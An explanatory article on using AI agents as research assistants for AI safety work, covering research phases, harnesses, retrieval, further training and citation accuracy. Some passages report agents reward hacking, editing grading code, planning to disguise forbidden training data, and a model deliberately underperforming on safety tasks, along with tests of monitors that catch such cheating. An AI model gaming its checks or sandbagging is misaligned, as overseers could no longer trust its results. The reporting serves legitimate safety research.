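# AI systems as research assistants for AI safety and alignment work

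## What a safety research assistant is and what it is asked to do

A safety research assistant is an AI system that people use for technical research on making AI safe. Some assistants only answer questions about published papers, while others design an experiment, run it and write up the result. Most of this research concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people intend. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) includes in that intent both explicit instructions and things users rarely spell out, such as truthfulness and safety. The assistants, and usually the systems they help to study, are language models, which are programs that learn from a large collection of text to predict what comes next and can then write prose and computer code.

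### One research question, from start to finish

A language model may name Canberra when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but agree with a user who insists that it is Sydney. This is called sycophancy. Researchers might test whether a certain training method stops a model from agreeing with users' false beliefs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI systems this problem and nine others in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six successive phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI took these phases from the research group Epoch AI, which drew up its own list of AI research tasks because the standard occupational database describes such tasks too broadly to track their automation.

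The project starts with a decision about what would count as an answer, usually by choosing a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues chose three benchmarks for scoring and held back a fourth, in which the user presses a false premise over several turns, to test whether any improvement carried over. They inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. An assistant can propose questions and look for existing tests at this stage, but in this case people chose the benchmarks.

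Design begins with reading. An assistant can search for earlier work and summarise it, and in this study four AI "librarians" wrote up each earlier method as a recipe that others could reproduce. Then somebody, or something, has to propose a method. The candidates here were mostly forms of post-training, which is training applied after a model has learned from its large text collection, to shape how it behaves. One that an assistant proposed for sycophancy goes like this. The model answers a question. A fixed template then pushes back ("Are you sure? I think it is …"). Under two contrasting instructions, the same model writes one continuation that holds to its answer and another that concedes. Training then minimises this quantity, the loss:

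loss = −log σ( β · log( π(held) / π₀(held) ) − β · log( π(conceded) / π₀(conceded) ) ), with β = 0.1

Here π(held) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply that holds firm, and π₀(held) is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, about 0.69. If the firm reply becomes twice as likely and the concession half as likely, the loss drops to about 0.63. Training therefore pushes the model away from its own tendency to give in, whereas plain imitation would only supply good answers to copy.

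Chat assistants and agents differ in how much of the work of building and running an experiment they can do. A chat assistant only returns text, so the researcher asks it for a training script, runs the script and pastes the error message back into the conversation. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, receives the output and picks the next command, for hours if necessary. A harness is the software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory, computing power, rules and a way to submit results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a simple harness in which nine copies of the company's model Claude each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code and a server that returned scores. In the sycophancy project, an agent wrote the training program, trained a small open model for about half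 an hour on a single chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and began again with a new idea. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments in this way, with little human help.

Analysis is harder than reading the score, because a model that gives in to pressure less often may have learned either to stand by true answers or to contradict everybody. One of the human researchers whom Chen and colleagues recruited for comparison, writing about the related problem of deception, planned for this by adding training items in which the pressure pointed towards the truth. An assistant can suggest such controls, break a score down by type of question, or read more transcripts than a person has time for. It can also draft the paper. Chen and colleagues had their agents write up each method before training, then froze the text so that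 nobody could later change the rationale to fit the results.

Assistants do most of their work in the middle of this sequence. In January 2026, the largest share of agent output at OpenAI was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Those figures cover all kinds of AI research, not just safety research. For alignment in particular, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude wrote almost all of the team's research code, ran standard procedures mostly by itself and read most of the transcripts.

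### Three types of alignment work

The six phases would suit nearly any AI project. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) instead divides alignment work by purpose. Empirical alignment research involves designing and running experiments, assuming some notion of what to aim for. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what to aim for, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

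Work on sycophancy includes all three. Whether the push-back training lowers the rate of caving is an empirical question. Deciding how firmly a model should hold a position when the user may know better is conceptual work, as is deciding whether a scripted "Are you sure?" resembles the pressure real users apply. A company does direct alignment work when it searches the training data of its next product for examples that reward flattery.

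Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research because one can easily imagine automating the rest of an experiment while people still choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues divided the work this way. In current practice, though, the people who run experiments usually design the tests too, and often find that the hardest part. If agents become good at raising scores before they become good at choosing which scores to raise, well-chosen scores become more valuable, so Cotton-Barratt gives priority to work on specifying them.

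The boundaries between these kinds of work are not sharp. Chen and colleagues also had one Claude model create training data for an early version of another, which is close to engineering. Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line between empirical and conceptual research in an essay series on the alignment problem. He expects empirical work to be easier to hand over to AI because people have long practice in judging ordinary science.

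### Gradable and fuzzy tasks

How much an assistant can do alone depends heavily on whether anyone can tell good output from bad. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call a task outcome-gradable when a measure fixed in advance can score the result automatically. An agent can then try hundreds of variations without a person checking each one. Wen and colleagues chose an outcome-gradable problem for their own agents, and noted that most current alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

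*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a spectrum of tasks from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. The paper's examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. Hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people judge it correctly. Problems arise with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard to supervise. Adding reviewers does not help much with these tasks if they all share the same bias.

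Alignment research has an unusually high proportion of these tasks. To make a model better at mathematics, a researcher can measure its performance, change the training and measure again. But researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm by giving it the chance to do so. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models or signals from inside the network, and then judge what these reveal about the real case. In the sycophancy project, the benchmark score is gradable, but whether three benchmarks capture what is wrong with sycophancy is fuzzy. Confident experts could all be wrong about whether a cure that works on a model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would work on a far more capable one.

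The two kinds of task also occur together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous reply and how to present the findings, so the task is less crisp than it looks. All of these decisions affect what a person later concludes.

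Leike is more optimistic, pointing out that researchers have already made several areas of alignment measurable and that decisions of taste take up very little of the team's time. This is compatible with what Bowkis and colleagues argue, because a project's conclusion may depend on a judgement that took one afternoon out of several months.

### Why researchers want the help, and where the idea came from

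One reason is that the field, according to Wen and colleagues, has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. In an informal poll from late 2025 that Leike mentions, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

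The other reason is that the same tools are increasing the pace of AI development. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour in its research organisation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company published those figures, its chief scientist warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Carlsmith fears that AI labour will speed up the building of more capable systems while the work of making them safe is still limited by slow and scarce human labour.

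Leike, then at OpenAI, made this proposal in 2022, before the agents that now make it practical existed. He suggested that researchers need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for an "alignment MVP" (after the business term "minimal viable product"), meaning an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. His argument relied on the belief that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. If so, a person could pick the best of a hundred machine-written proposals without being able to write any of them. That August, OpenAI adopted the plan as one of three pillars of its alignment research, and expected its human researchers to move gradually from producing research to reviewing it. It argued that "narrower" systems, at human level only in the relevant fields, would be enough and would be easier to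 align than general ones. It also conceded that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if it were not properly aligned.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue the plan, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host described the plan as first working out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

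The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to their agents.

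Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, has updated the 2022 idea. *Alignment is not solved* sets the goal of a model that is as good at alignment research as the people who do it now, and that they would trust to do it better than themselves. Leike expects to reach this goal through small improvements to existing models. OpenAI has returned to the aim in a broader form. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it hopes to have an automated AI researcher that would do general research and, OpenAI adds, could also do alignment research.

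## Ways to specialise an assistant

A general language model learns a good deal about AI safety from its training text. To specialise it further, a team can write instructions for it, connect it to a collection of safety papers, build a harness around it, or train it further, listed from least to most expensive. Only further training changes the model's parameters, so the other three carry over mostly intact when the team switches to a newer model.

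### Instructions and project context

A team writes its instructions once, in a document that the software puts in front of every request. The instructions take up room in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Coding agents usually get them from a context file stored alongside the code under a name such as AGENTS.md. In safety research, for example, Chen and colleagues wrote their agents a briefing that defined the alignment failure as a specific behaviour, listed the benchmarks with the untrained model's score on each, and set out the rules against cheating.

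At least one large company works this way too. David Demitri Africa relays Adam Jones's account that Anthropic staff hand as much of their job as possible to AI, using shared documents, tools and careful prompting, and report the limits they hit to the teams that train the models.

The best evidence on whether context files help comes from ordinary programming, and it is discouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 tasks, with and without context files. Files that the agents generated themselves made no significant difference to the share of tasks solved and raised the cost by 20 to 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised the share solved by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). They also raised the cost for GPT-5.2 from 38 to 54 cents per task.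 The agents followed the instructions in the files and so explored and tested more, which partly explains the higher cost. General overviews of the code, which model providers recommend, did not help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which covers three Python projects, also found no gain in correctness, though its sample was too small to rule out a gain of around 10 percentage points. It did find that selective context reduced wasted runs of the full test suite.

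A safety team should therefore probably keep the file for things that the agent can't work out from the project itself, like a rule that the results must include every random seed, and leave out the general introduction to alignment. Prohibitions are also worth including, such as a ban on reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the task. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study from Meta's research lab FAIR and three universities, Li, Jin and colleagues noticed that agents rarely engaged in reward hacking when the instructions explicitly forbade it. An agent can still break a written rule, however, and Chen and colleagues caught some of their agents planning how to disguise forbidden training data.

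### Retrieval from a collection of papers and posts

Retrieval supplies the model with passages that bear on the question at hand. In the common version, software cuts each paper or post into passages, and a second model turns every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The software does the same with the user's question and compares the question's list q with each passage's list d:

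similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software pastes the highest-scoring passages into the context window, and the model answers from them. A question about models that "play dumb" in tests can therefore retrieve a paper that uses only the word "sandbagging". The chatbot on AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, works roughly like this.

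Retrieval helps with facts the model never learned, such as results published after its training or a team's unpublished failures. It also lets the reader check an answer against the passage it came from, but it does not make the model better at judging whether that passage is right.

Collecting the documents and keeping them current takes much more work than searching them, and it is tedious in a field that publishes much of its work as forum posts. Setting up the search is worthwhile when answers have to cite their sources or when the material is private. It may also help with public papers. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, agents' performance seemed to suffer more when they lost a prepared literature survey than when they lost internet access.

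### Detailed direction with chosen sources

Li and colleagues combined instructions with a chosen collection of documents, and the effect was much larger than the one Gloaguen and colleagues found in coding. Li's team had an agent running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for other research agents over ten rounds. In each round, the agent produced ten tasks and several models tried to solve them. The aim was a low score, because a benchmark on which models already do very well can't measure much progress. Broken tasks also produce low scores, so AI judges checked the tasks for defects. The agent then revised the hardest version that had passed.

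In one condition, the agent received only general rules and chose its own subject. In another, a person added one sentence stating their intent. In a third, the person wrote a detailed specification and picked the source documents. The directed runs described below produced Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply really answers a reviewer's criticism.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
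|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The agent never saw the results from Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, so their lower scores indicate that the tasks were harder in general, not just tuned against Meta's own models. The gain was smaller on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on it with one sentence of direction and 84.4 with detailed direction.

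Advice during a run also helped when the agent was stuck. On SilentTrain Bench, a benchmark about bugs that quietly make a trained model worse, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92 after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run in two and gave one copy three instructions: make the tasks take hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 in that copy and 88.1 in the other.

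The comparison is limited because the undirected condition was a single run on a different subject, and because the detailed condition supplied the specification and the sources together, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the score fell by at least 28 points for all three models tested in every round, on both Rebuttal Bench and Graveyard Bench. The likely reason for the contrast with context files is that the coding tasks already stated their goal clearly, whereas deciding on the goal is a large part of designing a benchmark.

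### A harness with tools, compute and shared memory

A chat assistant may need only instructions and sources, but a model that runs experiments also needs a harness. Wen and colleagues built one that gave each agent ready-made functions for training and running models, and working code for earlier methods. They kept the logs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. In Chen and colleagues' harness, the agent starts each attempt in a fresh session and continues from a memory file of what it has tried and how it scored, so the context window doesn't fill up over a two-day run.

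Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on computing and model use for 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour. Chen and colleagues put model use alone at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Neither figure includes the labour of building the harness or closing loopholes as the agents found them. That work makes most sense for a project that will try many variations on a task that can be graded by its outcome. For a single experiment, an off-the-shelf coding agent is usually enough.

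The main lesson about harness design in the development logs of Wen and colleagues is to impose less structure. The lessons in the logs reflect patterns across many trial runs, but the team did not validate them at full scale. A fixed workflow, in which the agent proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained in full and analysed the results, did worse than no workflow at all. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, an agent following the fixed steps went on to full training anyway. An agent without prescribed steps would first run a small experiment to test the assumption.

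Preparing the ideas in advance also backfired. When Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas before the run, they clustered around a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work. The agents did much better when they started with broad directions and turned them into concrete ideas as results came in. Giving each of the nine agents a different direction kept them from all converging on the same approach. Chen and colleagues later started their agents from specific ideas by human experts, which made no clear difference.

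Wen and colleagues compared three ways for agents to find one another's results: a database with keyword search, a remote search service that the agents could query more freely, and a copy of all findings in each agent's workspace. The local copies worked best. Agents still sent keyword-like queries to the remote service, but when they browsed local files they came across findings they would not have known to look for. Local copies may well work best for a collection of safety papers too, if it is small enough to copy.

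The team also preferred to let the model choose its next experiment rather than use an evolutionary search that selects and varies ideas by their scores alone. Such a search may drop a whole idea when a run fails because of a badly chosen setting, whereas a model that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again.

Chen and colleagues' harness is stricter. It requires a write-up before training, and each attempt must wait until a monitor, another AI model, approves the code. These steps are meant to make the work understandable to people and to catch cheating, so they do not really contradict the advice to impose less structure, though they may reduce performance somewhat.

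A monitor is only useful if it can find cheating in a very long record. Li and colleagues tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, all containing reward hacking. In 41, the agent cheated of its own accord. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert the cheating into a real run, for instance by editing the grading code to keep only the best random seed, and then adjust any later output that this would have changed. Two more models audited the results, and people settled the disagreements. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack.

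The monitor reads the whole record and lists the offending commands. Precision is the share of the listed commands that really are hacks, and recall is the share of the hacks that the monitor lists. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 of 64.9 out of 100, averaged over the records. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 53.0 and GLM-5.2 only 32.3. Because every record contains a hack, these scores don't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. It is also unclear how closely the inserted hacks resemble those of an agent trying to hide them.

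### Further training of the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good work, such as the full record of a well-run audit. If the example consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, following a prompt x, training minimises

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. This is how the model learned to predict text in the first place, except that somebody has now picked the text.

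Reinforcement learning needs a task and a grader, but no finished example. The model makes several attempts, the grader gives each one a reward r, and training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = r − (average r over all the attempts)

Many versions also divide this by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to find a fault that researchers have planted in another model, and two succeed. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25 before that division. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be hard for that model but within its reach.

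These requirements largely determine which method to use. One of Epoch AI's interviewees explained that fine-tuning can work from a single good example, so it is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. In safety research, that would favour fine-tuning for tasks like critiquing an argument, and reinforcement learning for finding planted faults. Wen and colleagues suggest using their agents' logs as training data, because the logs include the failed ideas that published papers leave out.

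Li and colleagues trained models in two skills that a research assistant needs, using coding and writing tasks rather than safety research. To teach models to work with people who reveal their requirements gradually, they built AutoInteract. It uses logs of real programmers to work out how users behave, including how vague they are and how often they change their minds. An AI model then plays such users in conversations about coding problems that have automatic tests. A conversation goes into the training set only if the model to be trained scores at most 40% on it and a stronger model scores at least 70%.

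After reinforcement learning on these conversations, a model with four billion parameters went from solving 23.0% of the problems in a multi-turn programming test to 43.2%, and one with 27 billion went from 37.2% to 50.6%. In a test of repairing real software with a simulated user, the smaller model improved from 6.0% to 20.6% and the larger from 34.9% to 38.5%. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of coding problems without the conversations lowered the larger model's score to 27.1%.

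However, the simulated user's correction effort rose from 3.78 to 6.58 with the smaller model and from 2.91 to 3.44 with the larger one. The gains also depended on the automatic tests. When an AI judge selected the training data instead, the smaller model's average over all the benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 25.0, about the same as the 24.7 it reached without any of the method's main components. This is a problem for safety research, where many tasks have no such tests.

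Good writing has no automatic test either, and AI judges are a poor substitute. Li and colleagues had models write a missing section of a published paper, then asked AI judges to compare it with the expert's original. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6% of cases, and in every case when they graded against model-generated criteria. Training on such judgements would reward the wrong things. RL-XAR addresses this by searching for criteria that rank the expert's version above the model's, training the model on them, and then searching for new criteria that capture the remaining faults.

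This training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score on paper sections from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the human original gets 10. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.4. The 9.6 is the trained model's lowest score on three sets of criteria, two of which were used in its training. In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original model by 16 to 2. On story continuations, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 and the preference was 19 to 1. On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute the small improvement partly to the weak judge they used in training. The criteria were also easy to overfit. After the first round of training on paper sections, the model scored 11.0 on the criteria it had trained on, above the human original, but its score on the next set fell from 10.4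 to 7.0.

In *Athanor* (2026), four agents post-trained a four-billion-parameter base model in 104 hours for about $12,000. It scored 67.3 on six tasks, against 66.5 for the version its maker had released. A model of that size would be a weak researcher, and training a leading one costs far more. Outsiders can seldom train the strongest models freely, because most of the companies that make them don't release the weights. Further training is therefore a last resort, for when the model still lacks a skill despite good instructions and tools, and there are enough examples or gradable tasks to teach it.

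### Tasks for training and testing safety research

Companies now sell reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and software in which models practise. SemiAnalysis likened this business to selling shovels in a gold rush. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that AI companies already build or buy safety research tasks, and that at least two small firms, Trajectory Labs and dmodel, specialise in them. Y Combinator's *dmodel* page says the firm was founded in 2024 and has a team of six. Extruct AI, a company directory, describes dmodel as a partner of leading labs that builds environments for open-ended research tasks, but the entry deserves little weight because it also names the customer-service company Zendesk as a competitor. frmsaul does not identify any buyers or report what the training achieved.

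The post mainly proposes a large public benchmark for safety research, provisionally called AISafetyResearchBench. Existing benchmarks such as AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench each cover one part of the field. The new one would consist of tasks that can be graded by outcome, which the post calls "number-go-up" tasks. Examples are auditing games, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and post-training problems on small models. Researchers could use the scores to decide which model to give each task. The scores might also expose a model that underperforms on purpose. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. The benchmark would also give AI companies a leaderboard to compete on, which would increase demand for training tasks.

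In November 2026 this was still an outline. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to choose the metrics and that some safety problems would not fit. Some safety research also makes AI more capable in general, but frmsaul expects this effect to be small compared with that of the money and talent already going into capabilities.

A limited search found no published model trained specifically for safety research. Chen and colleagues propose two narrower models as future work. One would learn from past generations of AI systems to predict how the next generation will fail, and the other would predict whether a proposed fix will work before anyone runs the experiment. The best-known results of 2026 came from general models in a specialised environment. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, and Chen and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. If AI companies train on safety research tasks,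 though, their general models already have some specialised training that outsiders can't see.

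## Searching and summarising the literature

The retrieval already described, in which a model answers from passages that software has fetched, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Comparing embeddings is only one step. The other steps determine what the assistant can find, and a mistake in any of them can end up in the answer.

### From a collection of papers to a cited answer

The builders first collect the documents and remove menus, comment threads and duplicates. They also choose a passage length, often a few hundred words. Short passages give precise matches but may separate a result from its caveats, while long ones mix several topics in one embedding. An index then stores each passage's embedding with the document's title, author and link.

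When a user asks a question, the model receives the closest passages from the index with an instruction to cite them, and the interface turns its citations into links. Because the links come from the index and not from the model's memory, they normally lead to real documents. The model may still misread a passage or attach a link to a claim that the passage doesn't support.

People in AI safety began building such tools early. *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides from that April, shows the whole design: a collection that its builders keep up to date, a search for relevant passages and a language model that writes the answer. The slides also quote an offer of $5,000 for a conversational agent that would take people quickly through the usual bad arguments about alignment. In the discussion of *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, the makers of one early prototype asked users to send in questions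 it had answered wrongly. The AISafety.info team built on that prototype. *AI Safety Chatbot* (markov, 2023) announced the result in December 2023 and warned that the chatbot might be inaccurate even though it cites its sources.

The chatbot searches a collection that the same community maintains. According to StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, it contains research papers, books, course readings and the full contents of many blogs. A preview copy of AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* from March 2026 still describes the same basic steps and warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up. By then, general assistants could search the web themselves, so the chatbot's main remaining advantage was its selection of sources.

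### Four librarians and a shared survey

An agent about to design an experiment needs more detail than a person with a question. In the harness that Chen and colleagues built for their automated alignment researchers (AARs), four librarian agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey the literature in parallel before any AAR proposes a method. One covers general safety training methods, another methods for the particular alignment failure, a third why the failure arises and how the usual measures of it can mislead, and the fourth recent work in neighbouring areas. Each librarian checks the shared survey for duplicates before adding to it.

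An entry in the survey explains when an idea should help and when it shouldn't, gives the loss, and lists the steps and settings needed to repeat the work. The AARs can add entries during the run. One AAR working on sycophancy wrote up a way to keep a model from losing general abilities while it learns to resist pressure. The method uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. When the model in training answers a prompt that contains pressure, training moves its answer towards the one the teacher would give without the pressure. An agent can turn an entry like this directly into code.

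Chen and colleagues tested how much the reading helps by removing parts of the harness. They measured the headroom closed, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes 25% of the headroom. The figures below are geometric means over the sycophancy benchmarks, so a method gets zero unless it improves every benchmark. Each figure is for the best acceptable method among the first 150 that the agents tried.

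| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 23.3% |
| No forum for sharing results | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a prepared literature review | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

The agents lost about six points without the forum and nearly nine without the literature review. Losing only internet access did not detectably lower their score. Both runs used to measure the effect of the review were done without internet access, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents lose the prepared review and can still search the web, which is the choice most teams would face.

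Even the order of these results is uncertain. Each result comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table. The agents without internet access also beat those with the full harness, which is more likely due to chance than to web access doing harm. A literature phase uses few resources and is probably worth including, but the evidence is too weak to count on a nine-point gain.

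### When every agent reads the same papers

For each alignment failure, the agents mostly settled on one kind of training. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own better answers, in this case those that did not give in to the user. This approach built on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards one reply and away from another. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, when the results favoured it.

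Human suggestions did not keep the search broad for long. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured their diversity by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. H is 3 bits when all eight families are equally common and 0 when every method belongs to the same one. Teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, both were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly what one gets if 92% of methods belong to one family and 8% to another.

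Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. The deception results fit this explanation, since the best human idea and the best AAR method both centred on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. But the agents were also copies of one model and watched the same leaderboard, and either of these could have narrowed their search.

Across the ten alignment failures, agents that explored more widely did not get better scores, so convergence may do little harm when the goal is to raise a benchmark score. It matters more when a team wants to know whether the field has overlooked something, because five agents working from the same reading list are likely to miss the same things. Filtering for novelty had more effect than human starting ideas, though on different failures. When an AI judge accepted only methods it rated as sufficiently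 new, the best ones scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test with multi-turn conversations, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### How accurate the citations are

Many researchers now leave the search to a "deep research" agent, which writes its own queries, reads the results, looks for gaps and produces a report of several pages with citations. These agents seldom invent references. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a research agent for business studies, cites earlier findings that language models working alone invent between 14 and 95% of their references. In its own test, several agents each wrote twenty literature surveys. Every reference was looked up in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and people examined the ones without a match. BizSage invented none of its 894 references, while two competing agents invented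 five and two. The other agents gave no citations.

Some invented references get published. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a paper that classifies 100 of them from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

A real reference may still be wrong in its details. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that AI systems had found and a human expert had not. Few were fabrications, but many had mismatches. The most reliable system, ChatGPT Deep Research, invented none, and 78% of its references were perfect. The study tested models from mid-2025, so current ones may well do better.

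Checking that a source supports the sentence citing it is harder than checking that the source exists. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's Deep Research credited a researcher named Kulkarni with work on a topic. Kulkarni had published on that topic, but Deep Research cited a different paper. Checking that the reference exists would not catch this error.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two larger tests. In the first, which used 100 research tasks at PhD level, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with web search. At those rates, a review with 50 citations would contain about 11 unsupported claims if written by Deep Research and 3 if written by Claude. The second test used 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity,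 and the best system scored 65% on citation quality. The tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so the 94% and 65% scores cannot be used to compare the systems.

Relevance and coverage are weaker still. About 40% of the valid citations from InternAgent-1.5, one of the agents in the *BizSage* comparison, came from unrelated fields. In the physics study, ChatGPT-4o and the human expert together produced 396 references, only 17 of which were on both lists. The expert judged 84 of the model's references irrelevant, but others were relevant papers the expert had missed, so either list alone would have represented the field poorly.

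None of these tests focuses on AI safety, where much of the work appears as forum posts. CrossRef does not register most of these posts, so an automatic check against its records would flag many genuine sources.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

If a search finds nothing useful, the model can admit it or fill the gap from memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of what models do when they don't know a fact. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

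wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

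A model that answers most questions correctly can still guess often on the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had a net score of 67. The scale suggests that the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, out of 100 questions the model got about 79 right and 12 wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 9. It would then have given wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%.

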